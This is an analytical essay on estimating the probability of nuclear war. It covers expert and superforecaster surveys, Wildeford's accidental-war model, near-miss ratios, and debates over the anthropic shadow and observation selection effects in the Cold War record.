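The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on three workshops in 2024, at which 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis was set in 2029 and began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state.

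For one crisis with China, their answers for that last stage differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, all-out nuclear war would come after 11 seconds on average by one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Expertise made no difference to how likely people thought escalation was.

Part of this spread has no practical meaning, since one in 10 billion and one in a quadrillion both amount to "never". But participants also disagreed about how the same initial crisis would lead to all-out war. One was almost certain that any all-out war would come directly from the crisis, while another was certain that it would come only after every intermediate stage.

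### A 2 percent estimate for 2022 to 2032

The forecaster Peter Wildeford (2022) applied the simple model to accidents and false alarms in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wildeford counted ten accidental incidents that had some real chance of leading to a nuclear exchange. In seven, computers wrongly identified something harmless as an attack, and in the other three, one side misread what the other was doing.

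He put the chance of another such incident between 2022 and 2032 at 28 percent, and the chance that any one incident escalates at 5 percent. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1.4 percent for the decade, or 1.6 percent after allowing for more than one incident, which he rounded up to about 2 percent. He thought the risk of any nuclear exchange, including a deliberate one, was about 6 percent.

About half of the incidents behind the 5 percent figure are hypothetical. Wildeford started with a guess of roughly 10 percent, which his formula treats as 11 earlier incidents, one of which led to war. Adding the ten real incidents, none of which led to war, gives one in 21, or 4.8 percent. The same method gives very different answers for other starting guesses.

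| Starting guess | Escalation probability after ten incidents without war | Risk for the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 11 (Wildeford's) | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Ten incidents are too few to choose between these rows. By the method used earlier for accidental explosions, they rule out only an average escalation probability above about 26 percent. Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, commented on the post that a starting guess of 10 percent seemed rather high. (He also objected that survivors see a biased record, which would mean the estimate is too low.)

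Wildeford's figure of 5 percent per incident makes sense only for a short list of the most serious incidents. Baum and colleagues collected 59 incidents besides the 1945 war. If each had had a 5 percent chance of escalating, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only about 5 percent.

### Have incidents become rarer?

Wildeford's estimate depends heavily on his claim that the danger has fallen. Ten incidents between 1945 and 2022 is one every eight years or so, but a 28 percent chance per decade means only one every 30 years. Using the long-run average would have raised his estimate of the risk for the decade to about 6.5 percent.

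He gave several reasons for the lower rate. Incidents were most common in the 1960s, and he found none after the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Warning technology had improved, the world had far fewer nuclear weapons than in the 1980s, and relations between the great powers had been better since the Cold War, although he acknowledged that that period might be ending.

The gap since 1995 is unlikely to be chance. At the long-run average rate, the probability of 27 years without an incident would be only about 3 percent, or somewhat higher if incidents tend to cluster. But the gap is in known incidents, and one commenter thought secrecy might explain it. Wildeford had relied on documents becoming public after about 25 years, which is close to the length of the gap. That 25-year rule is also American, and other countries are less open.

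The list looks incomplete. Six of the ten incidents were mainly American, three were Soviet or Russian, and one, the Cuban missile crisis, was both. The list has none from the other seven nuclear powers. It seems more likely that they have kept a serious false alarm quiet than that they have never had one. The list also leaves out the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan less than three months before Wildeford's post.

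Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation, though. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached the press quickly, and Yeltsin talked about the Norwegian rocket the next day. If incidents were still as common as in the 1960s, a few of the recent ones would probably have become public too.

Another commenter argued that the risk might be rising even if each warning system has become more reliable. If China adopts launch on warning, a third large country could start a war because of a false alarm, and the commenter thought this would raise the risk by at least half. Three large nuclear powers may also be less stable than two. Modern warning systems are bigger networks with more parts that can fail, and new weapons create new ways to misread an attack. For example, if the United States fired many stealthy conventional cruise missiles deep into China during a war, Chinese commanders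 might think their nuclear silos were under attack.

The increase of at least half is a guess, but some increase is plausible. Some of Wildeford's reasons for optimism have also weakened since 2022. According to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the long decline in warhead numbers to reverse, and says countries are taking weapons out of storage and putting them on missiles and aircraft. The number of warheads has little effect on how often radar errors occur, but keeping more warheads ready to fire could make an error more dangerous.

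### A ratio borrowed from industry

The escalation probability could be estimated from a field where near misses sometimes end in disaster, rather than guessed. Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, tried this in *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*. He inferred from industrial safety research that there are about 100 near misses for every real accident. He also assumed that there had been many more nuclear near misses than we know about. He concluded that nuclear war had been very probable and that we live in an improbable world in which it did not happen.

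The industrial figures vary too much to support this. Estimates range from about 50 to 3,000 near misses per accident, depending on the industry and on what counts as a near miss. Turchin chose a figure near the low end, which implies a higher risk, because he thought the riskiest fields would account for most of the danger. Readers questioned that choice in the comments. The table shows how likely at least one nuclear war would have been under different assumptions.

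| Number of near misses | One disaster per 100 near misses | One disaster per 3,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 45% | 2% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 18% |

When one reader varied both the ratio and the number of near misses, the estimated chance of nuclear winter ranged from 0.2 to 63 percent per century.

There is no good reason to expect the ratio of near misses to disasters to be the same for nuclear weapons as for factories. A factory's near misses include any slip that workers bother to report, while the nuclear ones are mostly incidents dramatic enough for historians to write about, which would mean fewer near misses for each disaster. But people may take more care when a mistake could destroy their country, which would mean more near misses for each disaster. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

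### Ten near misses at 25 percent

Estimates that seem reasonable one at a time can be implausible together. Julia Galef, who hosts the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, noticed this in a 2021 conversation with the philosopher Toby Ord. She said she would have given many of the famous near misses about a 25 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. But if ten independent near misses each had a 25 percent chance, the probability of avoiding war in all of them would be:

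0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056, or about 6 percent

Galef took this as a reason to doubt her ability to judge such cases. Ord agreed that very large totals suggest the estimates are wrong. He added that people have written very little about how to assign probabilities to past events when we already know the outcome.

The estimates are probably too high, although they could be right and the world very lucky, since things with a 6 percent chance do happen. For ten near misses to leave at least an even chance of peace, each could have had no more than about a 7 percent chance of leading to war.

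People may overestimate the chance that a near miss would have led to nuclear war because they use the probability of the most frightening step for the whole path. Hellman's 25 percent for B-59 is the chance that the crew would have used the torpedo. If the chance that Kennedy would then have responded in a way that led to nuclear war was one in four (another invented figure), the total chance of nuclear war from B-59 was about 6 percent.

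The near misses may also not be independent. Suppose we think it equally likely that leaders and officers are generally cautious or generally reckless. Each near miss has a 1 percent chance of ending in war if they are cautious and a 49 percent chance if they are reckless. The average is 25 percent, as in Galef's estimate, but the chance that all ten near misses end peacefully is now about 45 percent, because if leaders and officers are cautious, that happens about 90 percent of the time.

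This makes the past less surprising, but it does not justify using 25 percent as the chance that the next near miss leads to war. After ten peaceful outcomes, we should be almost sure that people are cautious, so the chance of war from the eleventh near miss falls to about 1 percent. This estimate holds only while people stay as cautious as they were. A selection effect, which needs separate treatment, could also explain why the record looks so fortunate.

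### The limits of case studies

James Scouras, who contributed to the same book as Hellman, is more doubtful about numerical estimates of the risk. He considers the history of close calls essential in *Reflections* because it shows how many unexpected ways a nuclear war could start. But close calls are rare and unlike each other, the known facts may be biased, historians interpret them differently, and the future may not resemble the past. Estimating the risk from these cases also requires expert judgment, which adds more subjectivity.

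Expert estimates of the probability of nuclear war cannot make up for knowledge that no one has. Scouras notes that many experts, even statisticians, are bad at estimating probabilities and too sure of their answers. Step-by-step risk assessment has worked mainly for engineered systems such as nuclear power plants and the space shuttle, which, unlike nuclear war, do not involve adversaries who change their plans in response to each other.

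He thinks the effort has some use. If a careful study found that experts' estimates ran from very low to very high, that would be a good argument against being confident that the risk is low. The Carnegie workshops found much the same thing.

Scouras also objects to calculations that multiply a constant yearly risk over many decades, because the world changes too quickly for anyone to know the risk that far ahead. The political scientist Matthew Bunn is more worried about the long term, and warns in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) that even a yearly chance of one in 1,000 adds up to nearly 8 percent over 80 years.

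A constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of war within a century. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year but falls steadily, halving every ten years, the total chance of war never exceeds about 14 percent, however long the period. The long-term danger therefore depends on whether the yearly risk keeps falling, which we can't determine from the number of past near misses.

### What forecasters expect

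*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on the subject. In it, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting, estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters.

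Two years earlier, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting platform Metaculus recruited professional forecasters to answer a similar question. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports their estimate, a 0.35 percent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022. The table shows these forecasts as approximate yearly risks.

| Source | Event | Chance given | Approximate yearly risk |
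|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | 1% a year | 1% |
| Wildeford | Any nuclear exchange, 2022–2032 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Wildeford | Accidental nuclear exchange, 2022–2032 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

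These events differ, since a nuclear exchange could kill far fewer than 10 million people. But even the estimates for large wars differ by a factor of 20. Individual forecasters also disagree more than the medians show. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

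Past forecasts can't show which estimates of the risk are right. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that was the most likely outcome even if the 20 percent estimate was correct.

Expert opinion can also change faster than the risk probably does. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In late 2025, 22 percent expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, down from 48 percent a year earlier. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of nuclear use. Still, it is hard to see what could have halved the ten-year risk in one year, especially one in which India and Pakistan fought each other.

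Governments rely on numbers like these too. The Carnegie Endowment cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that American intelligence in the fall of 2022 saw a 50 percent chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Bunn gives the same percentage, but for a Ukrainian counteroffensive that threatened Crimea. The Russians withdrew from Kherson before Ukrainian forces encircled them, so the Kherson forecast was never tested. It apparently still led the United States to warn Moscow about the consequences of nuclear use.

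Williams and colleagues also asked participants how particular events would change their forecasts. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but an accidental nuclear explosion would not change the median forecast. If learning that such an explosion had happened would not change someone's estimate, learning that none had happened should not change it either, because the original estimate is an average over the two possibilities. Many of these forecasters therefore seem to think that accidental explosions have almost no bearing on the chance of a catastrophe.

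## Whether survivors see a biased record

If a nuclear war killed everyone, no one would be left to study the record. Even if near misses like those of 1962 usually led to war, a few worlds might get through all of them by luck, and people there would see, as we do, a record in which no near miss led to war. Galef's puzzle is that ten near misses, each with a 25 percent chance of war, would all end peacefully only about 6 percent of the time. One possible answer is that the near misses were as dangerous as they look, but nearly everyone able to ask about them lives in a world where they ended peacefully.

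This would be an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave fewer observers, or none. It resembles ordinary survivorship bias. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a man who seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it. Much of the dispute is about which of these cases the nuclear record resembles.

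### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is mainly about natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate how often these happen partly from old craters and ash. But if a 100-kilometer asteroid had hit the Earth in the last million years, there would be no humans to find the crater. The worst recent catastrophes are therefore missing from any record people can study. Ćirković and colleagues called this missing part of history the anthropic shadow, and argued that it makes estimates of catastrophic risk too low.

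Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which happens with probability *P*. If it happens, humans survive it with probability *Q*. For people who exist today, the chance that it happened in their past is then:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or one in 11. The real chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. The error grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. (Ćirković had published an earlier version of the model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).)

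Researchers can sometimes get around this problem. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that life's survival for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-destroying events are rare. They instead used the ages of planets to set an upper limit on how often such events happen. If they were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Nobody can do the same for nuclear war, because we have no sample of other civilizations.

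Ćirković and colleagues left nuclear war out of the hazards their model covers. They thought it is generally hard to learn about human-made dangers from the statistics of the distant past. Others have applied the idea of a biased record to the Cold War.

### The nuclear fine-tuning argument

The most detailed attempt, Reed's *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* (2022), borrows the form of an argument about God. Some philosophers think the universe looks designed, because galaxies, stars and planets could not have formed if gravity had been much weaker relative to electromagnetism. Others reply that if there are many universes with different physical laws, observers will find themselves only in those that allow life, so no designer is needed.

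In Reed's version, the designers are the people responsible for nuclear deterrence and weapons safety, and the clean record seems to show that they did their work well. Reed replies that if there are many versions of the Earth, most people will live in peaceful ones even if the designers did badly. Reed also quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of US Strategic Command, whose view was closer to the original argument. Butler credited survival to "some combination of skill, luck, and divine intervention", and suspected that it was mostly the last of these.

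Reed's formula gives the share of people who have a nuclear war in their past:

Y = AX / (AX + B(1 − X))

*X* is the share of worlds that have a war, *A* is the average population of those worlds, and *B* is the average population of the others. Reed assumes that a global nuclear war would reduce the population by 95 percent, so *A* is 0.05 if *B* is 1. If half of all worlds have a war, *Y*, the share of people who live in those worlds, is 0.025/0.525, or about 5 percent.

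The table applies the formula to other levels of risk.

| Share of worlds that have a war | Chance that a particular world has none | Share of people with no war in their past |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 5% | 51% |
| 99% | 1% | 17% |

If there is only one world, a peaceful history is about 20 times as likely at a risk of 1 percent as at a risk of 95 percent, so it is good evidence that the risk was low. For someone who reasons as if they were a random person from many worlds, a peaceful history is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Under Reed's argument, a peaceful history is therefore much weaker evidence of safety, but it still counts fairly strongly against a risk of 99 percent.

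The argument works only if many worlds exist, which Reed takes as a premise. It also depends on how many people a war would kill. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post on whether deterrence worked, points out that a war between the superpowers would have left many survivors. The bias is roughly the ratio of today's population to what it would have been after a war. If three billion people out of eight billion survived, and half of all worlds had a war, 73 percent of people would live in worlds without one, well below Reed's 95 percent.

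*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an essay that rejects the anthropic shadow, credits Michael Vassar with the point that people would rebuild after a nuclear war. If such wars were very common and survivors had enough children for populations to recover, most people would live after a war, and we should expect to find traces of it.

Reed also exaggerates how surprising the record is. He assigns Damascus, Goldsboro, submarine B-59 and the Norwegian rocket a 50 percent chance each of global catastrophe, and calculates a 6 percent chance of surviving all four. Reed admits that nobody knows the real probabilities. But 50 percent is hard to believe for Damascus, where there is no sign that the warhead had begun to arm, or for the Norwegian rocket, which may never have required a decision from Yeltsin. If the real chances were a few percent each, surviving all four was likely, and selection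 is hardly needed to explain it.

### A single explosion would have left witnesses

Selection could help explain why people see no nuclear war in their past, but it explains the absence of accidental nuclear explosions less well. A commenter on *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, the version of Reed's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this point about Goldsboro. If the bombs had exploded, Americans would have known that one of their own bombers was there. Rural North Carolina was also an odd target, and a real Soviet attack would have involved many more than two bombs. If American leaders had realized that the explosions were an accident, there would have been no war and almost everyone would have lived.

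Even if an explosion had killed a million people, that would have been only about one in 3,000 of the people alive in 1961. In Reed's formula, *A* would be almost equal to *B*, and selection would make almost no difference. So if the crash caused an explosion in most worlds, a large share of people should have that explosion in their history books.

Another commenter concluded more generally that if people see many near misses that could each have destroyed one American town, selection is not a good explanation for why the towns are still there. The commenter thought the competence of safety engineers more likely had something to do with it.

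Reed replied that the United States might have blamed the Soviet Union and started a nuclear war. Even without an immediate war, an explosion in 1961 could have made the next year's Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Reed did not know how to determine whether American leaders would have recognized the bomb as their own, but had a gut feeling that they would not. Reed acknowledged that a single accidental nuclear explosion on American soil would have significantly changed the assessment.

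The disagreement is therefore about the escalation probability, and a simple model shows how much depends on it. Let *p* be the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion, and *e* the chance that such an explosion leads to nuclear war. Each accident then has three possible outcomes:

- no nuclear explosion, with probability 1 − *p*
- a nuclear explosion but no war, with probability *p*(1 − *e*)
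- a nuclear explosion and a war, with probability *pe*

Now count only people in worlds without a war, which gives selection as much influence as possible. A world avoids war in one accident with probability 1 − *pe*. Among the worlds that do, the share with no explosion is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pe*). After *n* independent accidents, the share with no explosion at all is that fraction multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that people in a world without war see at least one accidental explosion is therefore:

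1 − ((1 − p)/(1 − pe))ⁿ

The figures below are illustrative. They assume 20 accidents, each with a one in ten chance of causing a nuclear explosion.

| Escalation probability | Chance that 20 accidents cause no war | Chance that people in a world without war see at least one explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 0% |

If explosions rarely lead to war, survivors see almost the same record as an observer who would survive any war. With an escalation probability of 0.1, 85 percent of peaceful worlds have had an explosion, so the absence of one in ours would be real evidence that accidents are less dangerous than in the model. With an escalation probability of 0.9, four out of five peaceful worlds have had no explosion, even though the accidents were very dangerous.

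Podvig thinks most accidental explosions would probably not lead to nuclear war, which supports a low estimate of the probability of escalation. His evidence is thin and concerns Soviet leaders, while Reed is worried about American ones. But the commenter gives sensible reasons for thinking that Americans would have recognized their own accident, at least for a crash in peacetime.

Some accidents were more likely to escalate than others. An explosion at Thule would have knocked out a warning radar, and one during the missile crisis would have come at an especially dangerous time. A few cases like these do not change the result much. If two of the 20 accidents had an escalation probability of 0.9 and the other 18 had one of 0.1, the chance that survivors would see at least one explosion would still be 82 percent.

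Correcting for selection also raises the upper limit on the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion. For the 16 listed accidents in which a nuclear explosion was possible, the 95 percent limit was 17 percent per accident. After a full correction, it rises to 19 percent if the probability that an accidental explosion starts a war is 0.1, 29 percent if it is 0.5 and 67 percent if it is 0.9. The correction is small unless most accidental explosions would have started a war.

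The same reply applies to smaller nuclear wars. In the comments on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, an online post about the lessons of nuclear history, one participant noted that no human-made disaster has killed 10 percent of humanity, and put the toll of the Second World War at about 2 percent. Selection can't hide disasters of that size. If half of all worlds had a war that killed one person in ten, 47 percent of the survivors across all worlds would have such a war in their past. So the absence of even small-scale nuclear attacks since 1945 is mostly genuine evidence.

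The same participant acknowledged that this reply is much weaker if nearly all the danger comes from all-out war. A false alarm could lead directly to such a war. The model also covers this case if *p* is the chance that a false alarm convinces a president and *e* is the chance that a convinced president launches. If *e* is close to one, survivors will hardly ever find a case in which a president believed a false alarm, however often it happens. No such case is known, and this is probably the part of the record that a selection effect could distort most.

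### Surviving is still evidence of safety

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Anthropics made easy?* that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Many people conclude from the anthropic shadow that survival is no evidence either way, because they could not have observed anything else. Armstrong put the question to seven people at or around an effective altruism conference, and five gave what he considers the wrong answer. He admits that he had only recently worked out the right one himself.

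He thinks they confused two probabilities. Anyone who is discussing the Cold War must have survived it, however dangerous it was. But the question is how likely it is that the Cold War was safe, given that people survived:

P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival)

Survival was more likely if the Cold War was safe than if it was dangerous, so learning that we survived raises the probability that it was safe. The Cold War may still have been very dangerous, but that is less likely than it was before we took our survival into account.

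A commenter on Armstrong's post illustrates this with a game show. Six contestants face a dangerous challenge, which two survive, and six others face a safer one, which three survive. An interviewer who speaks only to survivors will find that 60 percent of them faced the safer challenge, although only half of all contestants did.

People alive today can still learn from having survived if they start with a judgment about how dangerous the Cold War looked in 1950, because they have not yet taken survival into account. One objection is that they already know they survived, so they have nothing new to learn from it. This is true of anyone who has already taken survival into account.

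Critics of the anthropic shadow also use a version of Russian roulette with two guns. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one without knowing which it is, pulls the trigger and survives. The critics argue that survival is evidence that the player picked the safer gun, and so a reason to keep it for a second round. Before the first shot, a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who plans to switch has about a one in 1,000 chance.

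Thomas applies this reasoning to the model that Ćirković and colleagues used. Survival affects the estimate in two ways that cancel out. Survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, but survivors also tend to see fewer catastrophes in their record than the true rate would produce, so the true rate should be higher than the record suggests. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues considered only the bias in the record.

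An invented example shows how the effects cancel. Suppose life has survived 11 periods, with one eruption in that time, and every eruption has a 90 percent chance of ending all life. Suppose also that the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11.

1. Life is about 281 times as likely to last through all 11 periods at the lower rate.
2. If life has lasted, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate.
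3. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

Someone who counted eruptions and ignored how deadly they were would also get 72 to 1. Thomas explains that the figure of 5.5 applies to people who already know that the true rate is one in two and that life has survived. They should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in 11. Real people instead know the record and want to find the rate.

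The more general model in the *Anthropic Shadow* paper, which allows for a series of disasters, even gives some support to this view. In that model, the more disasters people find in their past, the less likely it is that such disasters are usually lethal. The paper does not apply this to near misses, but by the same mathematics, ten near misses would be about 16 times as likely to pass without a war if each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war as if each had a 25 percent chance. That supports Galef's suspicion that 25 percent is too high.

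### Which people to count

The critics' case is strongest if there is only one world. If there are many, whether survivors see a biased record depends on which group of observers people should imagine they were picked from, and philosophers disagree about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in that group, called a reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is also evidence that there are many observers.

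*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* tests both assumptions on the Cold War. It compares a 99 percent risk of extinction with a 10 percent risk and treats the two as equally likely at the start. The chance of survival is 1 percent under the higher risk and 90 percent under the lower one. If there is only one world, both assumptions give odds of 90 to 1 in favor of the lower risk, and the anthropic shadow disappears.

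In the comments, readers imagined a universe with many planets that all face the same risk. For simplicity, each planet has as many people before its cold war as it would have afterwards.

| Assumption | Odds in favor of the low risk |
|---|---|
| One world, either assumption | 90 to 1 |
| Many planets, self-indication | 90 to 1 |
| Many planets, self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | About 48 to 1 |
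| Many planets, self-sampling only from people alive after their cold war | 1 to 1 |

Only the last row gives a full anthropic shadow. Everyone in that reference class has survived, so they can't learn anything from their survival. The essay calls this an odd choice of reference class, because people would learn nothing from having survived the past cold war but would still treat surviving a future one as evidence.

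Defenders have tried to justify a narrow reference class. One reader suggested counting only people who think about observation selection effects, most of whom started after the Cold War. A nuclear war would have destroyed many universities, so worlds that had such a war would contain far fewer of these people. This would make the bias stronger even if most of humanity survived. Reed, who believes in the anthropic shadow, was unconvinced by a similar suggestion and thought that any type of observer could be relevant.

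In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Alexey Turchin (2022) also defends a narrow class, writing that "qualified observers" appeared only about 50 years ago. He accepts that the self-indication assumption makes very dangerous worlds less likely, but argues that some of the shadow remains because all habitable planets share a minimum level of danger. If every civilization with nuclear weapons faces roughly the same high risk, there are no safer ones for us to be in.

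That would rescue the anthropic shadow argument, but only by assuming that the risk is high everywhere. Turchin makes this kind of argument about climate and the evolution of life, where scientists can model many planets. We have no similar evidence that every civilization would be as reckless with nuclear weapons as ours may have been, let alone more reckless.

The choice of reference class can decide the result. In the discussion of humanity's ability to coordinate, one participant assumed that people were equally likely to be competent or incompetent with dangerous technology. In the example, the chance that everyone survives is 70 percent if people are competent and 10 percent if they are not. In either case, there is a 20 percent chance that only one person in 20 survives, and otherwise everyone dies. After a peaceful history, the self-indication assumption gives an 87.5 percent chance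 that people are competent. The self-sampling assumption, applied only to people alive in the current year, gives 52 percent. Two people who agree about all the facts can therefore reach very different answers, which is a good reason not to base an estimate of nuclear risk on either assumption alone.

### Is selection an explanation?

Even if survivors see a biased record, that does not explain what prevented a war. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a 2014 essay, makes this objection using the example of King George VI, who had five siblings. Anyone who knows this must live in a world where he did not have six, but it would be a mistake to treat that as the reason he had only five. The essay argues that people make the same mistake when they point to their own existence to explain why the Cold War stayed cold.

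Its second example is a person who gets soaked by a sprinkler and asks why. The person wants to know who turned on the sprinkler, and the fact that nobody would have asked without getting wet doesn't answer that. Similarly, someone who asks why there was no nuclear war usually wants to know whether it was a coincidence or whether they had misjudged how the world works, and the fact that only survivors can ask doesn't settle which.

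Defenders replied that the comparison with the king's siblings is unfair because the number of royal children has hardly any effect on how many people are around to ask about them, but a nuclear war would have a large effect. They also pointed out that selection does explain some things, such as why people find themselves on the surface of a planet when most of the universe is empty space, where there is nobody to ask the question. In a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the writer Scott Alexander raised a similar problem, that if 99.9 percent of planets can't support life, it would be extremely surprising to live on one that can unless selection is part of the explanation.

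The defenders are right that selection explains why people live on a habitable planet, but the planet's distance from its star helps explain why it is habitable. Astronomers also know of many other planets, whereas we know of only one world that went through the Cold War. We would still need to find out what made that world peaceful. Even an outside observer who had watched the Earth since 1945 would need to find this out, because the fact that humans survived does not explain the peace.

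Turchin thinks the anthropic shadow matters in practice for a different reason, which he calls anthropic fragility. If a catastrophe is long overdue and only luck has prevented it, a small human action might set it off. He includes nuclear war among his examples. A reader of Reed's paper made the same point, arguing that war may be easier to trigger than people think and that leaders may be more likely to misinterpret accidents.

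This is a reasonable worry about untested parts of the system, such as a president's response to a convincing false alarm, but it is likely to be correct only if the anthropic shadow is strong. The balloon is also a poor comparison for nuclear forces as a whole, because people can study many of the safeguards on nuclear weapons directly but can't see how close a balloon is to bursting.

Reed also argues that survivors should examine the sequences of events that could lead to a catastrophe, as Hellman does, because a clean record might mislead them. Similarly, Ćirković and colleagues point out that astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby stars, without relying on the Earth's survival so far. For nuclear weapons, this approach means relying more on tests of switches, explosives and warning systems, such as the safety tests of the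 1950s.
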